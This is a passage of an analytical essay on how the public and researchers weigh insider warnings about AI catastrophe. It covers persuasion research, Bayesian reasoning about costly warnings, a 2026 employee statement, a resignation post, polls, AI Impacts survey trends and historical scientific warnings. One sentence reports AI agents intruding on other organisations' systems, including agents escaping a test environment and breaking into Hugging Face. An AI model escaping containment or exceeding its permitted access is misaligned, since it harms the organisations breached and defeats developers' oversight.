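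David and Turner explained this with self-categorisation theory, which Turner had helped to develop. People expect to agree with members of their own group, so when a fellow member disagrees, they wonder whether they have missed something. They expect outsiders to disagree, so an outsider's disagreement gives them no reason to reconsider.

The American psychologist William Crano described the reaction to in-group dissenters as a "leniency contract". Members want their group to hold together, so they hear the dissenter out without insulting her or arguing much against her, and in return they expect to keep their own opinion. But because they have taken in her arguments without answering them, their opinions on related subjects change instead. Crano used this idea to explain his 1997 experiment with Alvaro, in which students who heard a case against allowing gay men in the army changed their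 minds about gun control. The two attitudes tended to go together among such students, though the students saw no connection. In 1998 Crano and Chen reported that when related opinions shifted a great deal, opinion on the original subject sometimes followed later. A dissenter who seems to threaten the group itself can lose this leniency.

The evidence is mixed on whether a minority's arguments also shift people's views on related subjects. In the Bielefeld experiment on a basic income, the minority were the participants' fellow students, but their arguments had no extra effect on such views.

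Other AI researchers are likely to see a worried employee of an AI laboratory as a member of their in-group. If Crano is right, her colleagues will probably listen politely and keep their own estimates of the risk, but perhaps become more willing to let outsiders test their models. Nobody seems to have checked this. To most of the public, she is an expert from an industry they distrust. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The public may think better of a researcher, especially one who has just resigned.

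### Speaking against one's own interest

The result on abortion has two possible explanations, because the male confederates were in-group members and also seemed to have no personal stake. Other experiments show that people listen to an outsider who argues against his own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students an interview in which a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have either more power or less. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, but when he argued for stronger ones he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor, or more so.

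Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found something similar in 1978 with a politician's speech against a company that was polluting a river. Students who had reason to expect him to side with business thought him less biased, and agreed with him more, than students who had expected an environmentalist speech.

This reaction is reasonable, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why. A warning is stronger evidence when the speaker would have been less likely to give it if there were no danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. A lifelong campaigner against AI would have a 90 percent chance of warning her if the danger were real and an 80 percent chance if it were not. His warning multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125, which raises her estimate to about 11 percent.

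Now suppose the warning comes from an employee who will lose money if people believe him. There is a 20 percent chance he would speak up if the danger were real, and a 2 percent chance if it were not. His warning raises the odds of danger tenfold, from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9, so the reader's estimate rises to 53 percent. These figures are invented, and the 53 percent depends heavily on the 2 percent. Anyone who thinks employees have other reasons to sound alarmed will put the 2 percent higher and reach a lower estimate.

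### What 1,171 employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the technology might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Their one request was that the United States government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

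The signers asked for the means to slow down but did not call for a slowdown. Their statement gives no probabilities and does not mention extinction. Their personal comments, published beside it, differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the point at which AI becomes able to build ever better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Laura Weidinger of Google wrote only that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people should introduce it with care. Reporting that 1,171 insiders fear extinction would attribute Gao's alarm to everyone who signed.

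Signing also took little defiance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so their employees could sign without contradicting the boss. A rule that slowed every company would also hurt each of them less than slowing down alone. The signers were asking for something that could restrain their own employers, which gives their warning some weight, but they risked much less than the hypothetical employee who stood to lose money.

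The list also doesn't show what share of employees is worried, because that depends on how many people could have signed. The 1,171 signers would be 23 percent of 5,000 eligible people, 6 percent of 20,000, or about 1 percent of 100,000. People who didn't sign may not have disagreed. Some may never have seen the statement, some may have feared for their careers, and some may have been more frightened than the signers but thought the request too weak. The list proves that concern exists at several companies, including at the top, but it can't support a claim that "most", "a third" or "a small minority" of employees are worried.

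The missing number also affects how much the warnings are worth as evidence. Suppose a company has 500 employees like the one in the example above, each of whom decides independently and would warn with a probability of 20 percent if the danger were real and 2 percent if it were not. About 100 would warn if the danger were real, and about 10 if it were not. An outsider who hears ten of them warn of disaster might be alarmed by each warning, but she should be reassured if she knew that the other 490 had stayed silent. An anonymous survey of a random sample of employees would show what share of them are alarmed, which a list of names cannot.

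### A resignation in September

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The post soon had more than 150 million views (Fortune, 2026).

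Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces replies from two of Coxon's colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

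Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, also warned of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Coxon and Marks both wrote as if all AI developers shared the beliefs they described. Hubinger's figure is one person's probability estimate, and a high one. In the 2023 survey, 38 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, but with no time limit. A researcher who gives it a 10 percent chance within ten years is more alarmed than one who gives it a 10 percent chance of ever happening. Marks may be right about seniority inside Anthropic, but seniority made little difference in the survey, which covered a much broader group.

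Journalists then put Hubinger's number beside older ones. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk at up to 20 percent and Amodei at 25 percent. Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Axios gives Hinton's as the chance of human extinction, while *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the same figure as the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe. The four numbers are therefore estimates of at least two different outcomes.

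Coxon's colleagues already worked on AI safety and shared his fear, so he had no majority to win over among them. They did not attack him, and Hubinger disagreed only with the harshest part of his accusation, writing that Anthropic was trying its best. This looks like leniency toward an insider, but it is better evidence that he had described their views fairly than that dissent from inside a group persuades.

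Coxon's public success is also hard to attribute to his standing, since, as Lichtenberg points out, more senior people had said much the same. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more ready to listen by September 2026 because a backlash against data centres had been growing since the spring. He also mentions what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

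### The objection that it is all advertising

Critics answered that a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. They argued that Anthropic and OpenAI spread fear to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that only large companies could afford to comply with. The timing strengthened their argument, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of 2 trillion dollars.

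The objection fits Coxon poorly. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He still held shares in OpenAI, so he had a financial interest, but he had publicly accused OpenAI of recklessness too. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its rivals, which he would probably have left out if he were trying to make the most alarming case possible. He was worried about what pressure to race would make companies do later.

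The suspicion that warnings are marketing applies more strongly to people who still work at the companies and may profit from their success. But Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence would be poor marketing, since it gives customers and regulators a reason to be cautious. Axios replied to critics that its reporters had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies and found them increasingly frightened, and that these people see models the public does not. This supports their sincerity but doesn't show that they are right, and Axios itself called the warnings vague and impossible to validate.

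Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports a different complaint from Alex Bores, a New York legislator. He said that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. If he is right, the warnings are probably not a plot to bring in regulation, but companies can issue them with little risk to themselves, which makes an executive's warning less informative.

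Even a strong commercial motive would only reduce the value of a warning. Suppose the imaginary employee had a 10 percent chance of speaking up even if there were no danger, because fear sells. His warning would then double the odds of danger instead of multiplying them by ten, and the reader's estimate would rise from 10 percent to 18 percent instead of 53. The warning would be evidence that AI is safe only if employees were more likely to give it when there was no danger than when there was, which the marketing objection does not claim.

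### Polls before and after

Several organizations polled Americans about AI in the weeks after Coxon's post, and their results look dramatic beside earlier ones. YouGov asked the same question three years apart (YouGov 2023; YouGov 2026). Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll by the magazine The Argument. The figures on the speed of AI development come from Hendrix (2026), *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

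| Dates | Pollster and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human survival** | | | |
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 adults | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | YouGov, 1,099 adults | The same | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% said likely |
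| 24–27 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll, 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| **Speed of AI** | | | |
| 23–26 January 2026 | Fox News, 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% too quickly |
| 16–18 September 2026 | CBS News and YouGov, 2,051 adults | What AI companies should do about the speed of research and development | 55% slow down or stop |
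| 24–27 September 2026 | Quinnipiac, the same 1,202 adults | What companies should do about powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety | 77% slow down or stop |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast |
| 2–5 October 2026 | The Economist and YouGov, 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly | 71% too quickly |

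In April, 45 percent of YouGov's respondents were concerned about human survival, and in September, 73 percent of Quinnipiac's were. But Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is much weaker than YouGov's "will cause the end", so more people can agree with it. YouGov also offered the option "not sure", which 18 percent chose, while only 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Excluding those people, 54 percent of YouGov's respondents and 74 percent of Quinnipiac's were concerned, which shrinks the gap from 28 points to about 20.

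Wording could easily account for the rest. CBS News and Quinnipiac both asked adults in the second half of September what AI companies should do. In the CBS News poll, 55 percent favored slowing down or stopping, compared with 77 percent in the Quinnipiac poll, a gap of 22 points within about ten days. Quinnipiac's answer options mentioned safety, which probably made stopping sound more sensible.

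A small change of wording may affect how many people report concern. Early in 2026 YouGov found 41 percent of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 45 percent who were concerned about AI in April. AI is a technology, so if anything the broader question should have produced the higher figure. The difference is small enough to be chance, but naming AI may also have brought a particular danger to mind.

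The news reports added their own wording. On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) put "fear" in its headline, while The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described about two-thirds of respondents as seeing a moderate risk, which someone can do without feeling afraid.

The only pair of Quinnipiac questions asked before and after the resignation shows little change. In September, 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, though a question about daily life could miss a new fear of extinction. The Fox News and Economist questions about speed are the closest match in wording, and agreement rose from 59 to 71 percent between January and October. But different pollsters ran them, Fox asked about the *use* of AI, and the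 polls were more than eight months apart.

Coxon's resignation was one of many events in those months. Agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems. In one case, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay warning that no laboratory could safely keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. A few days later, Amodei publicly called for a slower pace, and President Trump rejected the idea. Other worries were already growing before these events. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to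 cut jobs had risen from 73 to 79 percent in a year.

None of the polls can separate these causes, and none shows whether the people who became worried had heard of Coxon. In an experiment, researchers could show his warning to a random half of a sample and vary what they tell people about him, for instance that he gave up his shares or that he still owns some in a rival company. The difference between the groups would show how much the messenger's interests matter.

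The political breakdown suggests that people may respond to their own side more than to researchers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about this rose from 42 percent of liberals in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 percent. The change may have come before September, but the questions about speed show a similar split. Between the January poll and October, the figure rose from 64 to 82 percent for Democrats and only from 54 to 59 percent for Republicans.

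If both parties' supporters had been reacting mainly to the experts, their views should have shifted by more similar amounts. Self-categorisation theory suggests that many people learn which warnings to take seriously from members of groups they identify with. After Coxon's post, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", which may have influenced conservative voters more than anything a former Anthropic employee wrote.

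## Does it help to say that the worried share is growing, and is it?

Writers often tell readers that experts are becoming more worried. The day after Coxon resigned, Axios wrote that AI executives and researchers "increasingly" see a race they cannot safely slow on their own, and quoted Jakub Pachocki and Coxon. Sandle presented the November 2026 survey of AI researchers as a sign that unease about the pace of development was "no longer" confined to a small group of safety campaigners. A minority may well seem more persuasive if people think it is growing, but writers need evidence that it is growing.

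### Hearing where a number is heading

Static norm messages describe how many people do or think something now, while dynamic norm messages describe a rise in that number. Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton introduced the distinction in *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative* (2017). They told some people that a minority of Americans tried to eat less meat, and others that the same share had *started* to do so in recent years. The second group was more interested in cutting back. Café customers who read the dynamic message while queuing were more likely to order a meatless lunch.

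Sparkman and Walton's explanation was that people conform to the norm they expect as well as the one they see. Someone who hears that 30 percent of people do something may conclude that most people don't. If she hears that the 30 percent started recently, she may expect that most people will eventually do it too, and act partly as if they already did.

Later results were weaker. Sparkman and colleagues tried similar messages on restaurant menus in 2020 and found a much smaller effect. Aldoh, Sparks and Harris reported in 2021 that a dynamic message did not make British participants more willing to eat less meat. If the effect is real, it is probably small and depends on the setting.

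These experiments were about behavior, and their messages described the readers' peers. A diner may join a trend because she doesn't want to be left behind, or because other people's success suggests that changing is easier than she thought. Neither reason applies to judging whether AI is dangerous. Nobody seems to have tested a message about a growing share of experts on any subject.

A trend in expert opinion is also an unusual kind of evidence about the risk itself. If a reader could predict that AI researchers will be more worried in 2030 than they are today, the researchers could predict it too, and they would have a reason to be more worried now. A rise in concern is informative when something new caused it, such as an experiment in which an AI system deceived its testers, but then a writer would do better to describe the experiment. If researchers became worried mainly because their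 colleagues were, their concern adds little evidence. Still, experts sometimes change their minds more slowly than the evidence warrants, so a steady rise can suggest that concern will keep growing.

### The same question in 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts' surveys are the best place to look for a trend because their questions barely change from round to round. The table compares the first three rounds, using figures from Grace and colleagues and from a commentary by Grace (2023). The first five rows are about the question on AI's long-run effects on humanity.

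| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving it at least 10 percent | – | 48% | 38% |
| Share giving it at least 50 percent | 3% | 9% | about 10% at most |
| Median chance of an "extremely good" outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share wanting society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

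The dashes mark comparisons that Grace and colleagues did not make. The last figure in the fourth row is an upper limit. In 2023, one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25 percent chance, so at most that many, and probably fewer, gave it 50 percent or more.

The median researcher's estimate did not change in seven years, but the share of very alarmed researchers grew between 2016 and 2022. Grace called this the most notable change in the data. The growth is unlikely to be chance. Even if only 167 people had answered the question in 2016, the number who answered the one about safety research, chance would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a hundred. A journalist could truthfully write that the share had tripled, and also that 91 percent of researchers still thought an extremely bad outcome less likely than not.

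One reader of Grace's commentary on an online forum took the rise from 3 to 9 percent to mean that almost all machine-learning researchers seemed to understand that they might be "the baddies". AI Impacts had reported, however, that a quarter of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. Another reader wondered whether the news that researchers were increasingly pessimistic could turn the public against AI research. A third replied that there was no consensus on catastrophe and that the median researcher still considered the field a net positive.

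The trend reversed between 2022 and 2023, when the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell by ten percentage points and the mean probability fell by five. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the fall in the share is too large to be chance. Respondents also gave slightly lower probabilities to extremely good outcomes, so their views moved towards the middle rather than simply becoming more optimistic.

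The drop came in a year when public alarm was rising. Between the two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and researchers signed two widely publicised open letters, including the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The 2023 respondents also gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, whereas the 2022 respondents had said 2060. Anyone judging the field by the open letters would probably have guessed that the alarmed share had grown.

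### Growth depends on the threshold and the starting year

The claim that a growing share of a field is alarmed can be true at one threshold and false at another. Among the hundred invented researchers, thirty said 10 percent and ten said 50 percent. Suppose that, a year later, five of the thirty have raised their estimates to 50 percent and fifteen have lowered theirs to 5. The share at 50 percent or above has grown from 10 to 15 percent, while the share at 10 percent or above has shrunk from 40 to 25. The median is still 5 percent.

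The real figures leave even more room for choice. One rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022, and another fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023. A campaigner can stop at 2022 and report a tripling, while a sceptic can start there and report a fall of a fifth.

Including other surveys gives a reporter even more starting points to choose from. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the two conferences AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022. The researchers' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent, on a question similar but not identical to AI Impacts'. With that result included, the medians run 5, 2, 5 and 5 percent, and a reporter who started from 2019 could say that researchers' fear had more than doubled by 2022.

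In Müller and Bostrom's poll from 2012 and 2013, respondents put an average of 31 percent probability on the two worst outcomes, the same figure Grace calculated for the 2022 survey. By that comparison, concern did not change in ten years. The 29 most-cited AI authors in the earlier poll gave 21 percent. If they are the better match for the later samples, concern grew by ten points, but a group of 29 is too small to settle the question.

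### From two venues to six

AI Impacts changed whom it invited in 2023. The first two rounds covered people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the 2022 invitations went to a randomly chosen half of them. In 2023 it invited everyone it could reach from those two and from four other venues, some of which cover a wider range of AI topics. If authors at the new venues were less worried, the alarmed share would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind.

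For the new venues to explain the whole fall, participants who had published only there would have to be half as likely as the others to give at least a 10 percent chance. About 58 percent of the 2023 participants had published at one of the original two conferences. If 48 percent of that group had still given at least a 10 percent chance, they would have contributed about 28 points to the total (0.58 × 48). The remaining 42 percent of participants would then have contributed only 10 points, which means that 24 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance. Grace and colleagues compared the two groups and found their opinions very similar, so the new venues probably explain little of the fall.

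Changes in who replies are harder to check. The response rate was 17 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023, and somewhat higher in 2016. A constant bias among those who reply would leave the trend roughly intact, but a changing bias could create a trend by itself. The bias could change as the survey becomes better known. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined say why, and two of the twelve who did so said they were partly trying to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI and attention being drawn away from other problems. If refusals like these became more common, the alarmed share of respondents would rise even if opinion in the field stayed the same.

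Katja Grace argues that recognition of the survey has had little effect on its results, since AI Impacts was almost unknown in 2016 and the median was 5 percent then too. That is good evidence about the median but weaker evidence about the share of respondents who answered 50 percent or more. Only about 50 people did so in 2022, so a few dozen of them replying or not replying could change that share a great deal.

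The surveyors also questioned largely different people each time. When the share rises, some researchers may have changed their minds, more worried people may have joined the field, or calmer ones may have stopped publishing. "Researchers are growing more worried" suggests that individuals changed their minds, and showing that would require asking the same people twice.

### Has concern grown by 2026?

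The 2024 round, with 1,580 respondents, adds a fourth point to the series, but the word "unsafe" in its title is not evidence of a trend. A reporter who wants to write "growing" should compare the share of respondents who put the risk at 10 percent or above with the 38 percent from 2023, and should also compare the response rates. AI Impacts appears to have contacted tens of thousands of people in 2024, which suggests a response rate of 8 percent or less, about half that of the previous round. Even a clear rise would describe opinion two years ago, before the systems and incidents that alarmed people in 2026.

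The November 2026 survey is the strongest sign of growth, since more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI. But that question differs too much from the 2023 one about the pace of progress to show a trend, and neither measures how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. Sandle's "no longer" is also misleading about when concern spread. It had reached well beyond campaigners by 2022, when nearly half of the researchers surveyed saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome.

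The public warnings of 2026 are weaker evidence of a trend. Chivers reported that leading AI scientists had *reaffirmed* Coxon's warning, but people who repeat a view they already held do not add to the number who hold it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counted slightly more signatures on the July statement than the 1,171 in other counts, but a list of names normally only gets longer, even if the share of worried employees is falling.

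It is still more likely than not that concern has grown since 2023. AI systems have become far more capable, and several people with access to the newest ones have said the danger is close. But researchers had similar reasons to become more alarmed between 2022 and 2023, and the alarmed share fell. Until somebody repeats the old question with a comparable sample, we can only guess whether a growing share of researchers give alarming estimates of catastrophe.

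A writer can make a firmer claim about safety research. "The share of AI researchers who want society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023" is accurate and describes a real change, although nearly all of the rise came before 2022. The figures may understate the change because respondents compared what they wanted with the priority safety research had at the time. If that priority rose between surveys, someone who wanted "more" in 2023 was asking for more than someone who gave the same answer in 2016.

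On catastrophe, the data support a less dramatic sentence: "In surveys from 2016 to 2023, the middle AI researcher consistently put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent, and in 2023, 38 percent put it at 10 percent or more." A writer who says instead that the number of researchers at 50 percent or above tripled by 2022 should add that the share at 10 percent or more fell the following year. If she presents growth as a reason to worry, readers could fairly take that fall as a reason to relax.

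## How often have minority warnings in science proved right?

People may judge the warning from the alarmed minority of AI researchers by how similar minorities have fared. Supporters can point to dissenting scientists who warned of a real danger, and sceptics to dissenters who frightened the public for nothing. Six cases, three of each kind, give an idea of what evidence lay behind such warnings and how people found out who was right. They cannot show how *often* minorities are right, because the proportion would depend on which cases someone picked.

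### Three warnings that came true

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs seemed an ideal product, having replaced refrigerants that were flammable, corrosive or poisonous. According to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, yearly sales of aerosol cans that used them had reached 2.3 billion by 1968.

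CFCs seemed safe because they hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland argued in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* that this also lets CFCs survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom. Both steps produce ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine atom can then repeat the process. Each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to teaching slides from Columbia University.

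Molina and Rowland based their case on chemistry and on the growing quantity of CFCs in the air. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and CFC manufacturers emphasized this. Many other scientists accepted the basic chemistry but were unsure how much ozone would disappear, and their estimates rose and fell for a decade as they measured the reactions more accurately.

In 1985, eleven years after Molina and Rowland's warning, British scientists reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica. The damage was much worse than the two had predicted. They had expected gradual thinning and did not know about reactions on ice clouds that speed up the destruction near the pole. In September 1987 governments agreed on a protocol to control CFC emissions, according to *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987).

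Alice Stewart, a doctor at Oxford, faced a stronger scientific objection. In the mid-1950s a growing number of children were dying of leukaemia, and she wanted to know why. Her team asked mothers of children who had died of cancer, and mothers of healthy children, about their pregnancies. In *Malignant disease in childhood and diagnostic irradiation in-utero*, Stewart, Webb and colleagues (1956) reported that children whose mothers were X-rayed while pregnant were almost twice as likely to develop leukaemia or another cancer.

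Critics replied that a mother whose child has died may search her memory harder than other mothers, a problem called recall bias. This bias alone could produce a result like Stewart's. Suppose ten in every hundred mothers in each group had an X-ray. If the bereaved mothers remember all ten and the others remember only five, X-rays will seem twice as common among the bereaved.

Britain's Medical Research Council commissioned a study to check. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *Alice Stewart and link between foetal x-rays and childhood cancer*, Michael Court-Brown, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill studied 39,000 children and found no link between X-rays in pregnancy and childhood cancer. Doll and Hill were famous for linking smoking to lung cancer, so their result carried weight.

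But leukaemia is so rare that there are few cases even among 39,000 children. Suppose one child in 4,000 normally dies of it during the years a study covers. Researchers would expect about ten deaths if X-rays were harmless, 15 if they raised the risk by half, and 20 if they doubled it. Chance would still keep the count at ten or fewer about one time in eight if the risk had risen by half, and about one time in a hundred if it had doubled. On these invented figures, a study of this size could cast serious doubt on a doubling but could easily miss a smaller increase.

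In 1962, six years after Stewart's first report, the Harvard epidemiologist Brian MacMahon confirmed the link using American hospital records, which did not depend on mothers' memories. Doctors took longer to accept the result, partly because X-rays were a popular way to examine a fetus. Obstetricians and radiologists united against her, according to *In memory of Alice Stewart*, an obituary by the maternity campaign group AIMS. AIMS adds that a ban on X-rays in pregnancy soon followed, but Right Livelihood's *Alice Stewart* describes a slower change, in which the practice "eventually" ended.

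The scientists who warned that COVID-19 spread through the air were proved right sooner. In July 2020, 239 scientists from 32 countries appealed to health authorities to recognise that people could catch the virus from tiny droplets floating in indoor air. Lidia Morawska, an air-quality researcher at Queensland University of Technology, led the appeal. QUT's *We ignore COVID-19 airborne spread indoors at our peril* (2020) lists aerosol physics and building engineering among the signatories' fields, as well as virology and medicine. The World Health Organization's advice at the time stressed contaminated surfaces and larger droplets, which soon fall to the ground.

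Morawska and Milton combined several kinds of evidence in *It is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*. Researchers had found the virus's genetic material in airborne droplets smaller than five thousandths of a millimetre, and experiments showed that the virus stayed infectious in droplets of that size. People in a restaurant in China had caught it without any known direct or indirect contact, according to Hospital Healthcare's *Airborne transmission should now be considered as a route for transmission*.

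None of this proved that people often caught the virus through the air. Genetic material in the air need not be infectious, and COVID-19 seemed to spread less easily than measles, which is airborne. Accepting the claim could also be expensive. The BMJ reported that hospitals that recirculated their air might have to install special filters and ultraviolet bulbs, diverting resources from treatment. Morawska answered that people should start by opening windows.

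The word "airborne" added to the confusion. In Harvard Chan School's *Scientists warn about airborne coronavirus infection*, the epidemiologist William Hanage said some people took it to mean that droplets could drift down streets and through letter boxes. The signatories meant spread within a room. Their claim also grew stronger as others repeated it. Morawska and Milton wrote that studies had shown "beyond any reasonable doubt" that people release viruses as they breathe out. In *Scientists Urge Consideration of Airborne SARS-CoV-2 Transmission*, Heidt applied the same phrase to the claim that the virus *spreads* indoors through tiny droplets, which was the point in dispute.

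The evidence accumulated without a single decisive experiment. Investigators found more outbreaks that close contact could not explain, including infections between people in separate rooms of quarantine hotels. In experiments, animals in separate cages infected one another through shared air. By spring 2021, less than a year after the appeal, the World Health Organization was telling the public that people could catch the virus by breathing the air in crowded, badly ventilated rooms.

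### Three warnings that failed

In 1968 Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, opened his bestseller *The Population Bomb* by declaring that it was too late to feed everyone. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, despite any emergency programmes. He had some grounds for alarm. The world's population was growing by about 2 percent a year, fast enough to double in 35 years, and India had recently needed huge shipments of American grain after two bad harvests. Other writers of the time also expected mass famine.

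Famines struck in the 1970s, for example in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but they killed far fewer people than Ehrlich had predicted. Food production grew faster than the population, largely because farmers planted high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice and used more fertiliser and irrigation.

Action therefore did help to avert the harm, but the forecast was still wrong, because Ehrlich had said that no action would be enough. It would have been reasonable to say that hundreds of millions might starve if farming did not improve. His book also deserves little credit for the action. Plant breeders such as Norman Borlaug had been developing the new wheat for years, and Indian and Pakistani farmers were already harvesting record crops when the book came out. Luck may have played a part too, since worse weather or a crop disease could have made the decade much deadlier.

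Iben Browning's forecast had far weaker evidence. Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, said there was a 50 percent chance of a major earthquake near New Madrid, Missouri, around 3 December 1990. He thought unusually strong tidal forces from the Moon and Sun would set it off. Some of the most powerful earthquakes in American history had struck New Madrid in 1811 and 1812, so people there took him seriously.

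Nearly all seismologists rejected the forecast, as Spence, Herrmann and colleagues (1993) recount in *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*. The tides added less stress than ordinary changes in air pressure often do. Almost identical tidal peaks in 1964 and 1982 had triggered no significant earthquakes. Based on past activity, the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake near New Madrid in any two-day period was about 1 in 60,000.

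One quiet day could not refute a 50 percent forecast, though. Someone who gave Browning's method an even chance of working should have lowered that estimate only to about one in three when 3 December passed without an earthquake. But Browning had made bolder claims. According to a memo by David Stewart, a geophysicist who supported taking him seriously, he was "virtually 100% certain" that a major earthquake would strike somewhere in a wide band of northern latitudes on or about that date. The world has about 110 earthquakes above magnitude 6 a year, or about five in an average sixteen days, but from 25 November to 10 December none reached magnitude 6.

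Preparing for an earthquake cannot prevent it, so the preparations do not explain why the forecast was wrong. Homeowners in Missouri alone still spent nearly $22 million on extra earthquake insurance, and school closures there kept up to 40,000 students at home. Spence and colleagues think seismologists made things worse by ignoring the forecast at first. A panel of experts did not publish a full rebuttal until October, after many people had already decided to prepare "just in case".

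A few critics of the Large Hadron Collider warned of a bigger disaster than either of these. Before the particle accelerator near Geneva started up in September 2008, they claimed that it could destroy the Earth. It would smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine, and some speculative theories allowed such collisions to create microscopic black holes. The critics feared that one might survive, grow and swallow the planet. Another worry was strangelets, hypothetical lumps of exotic matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.

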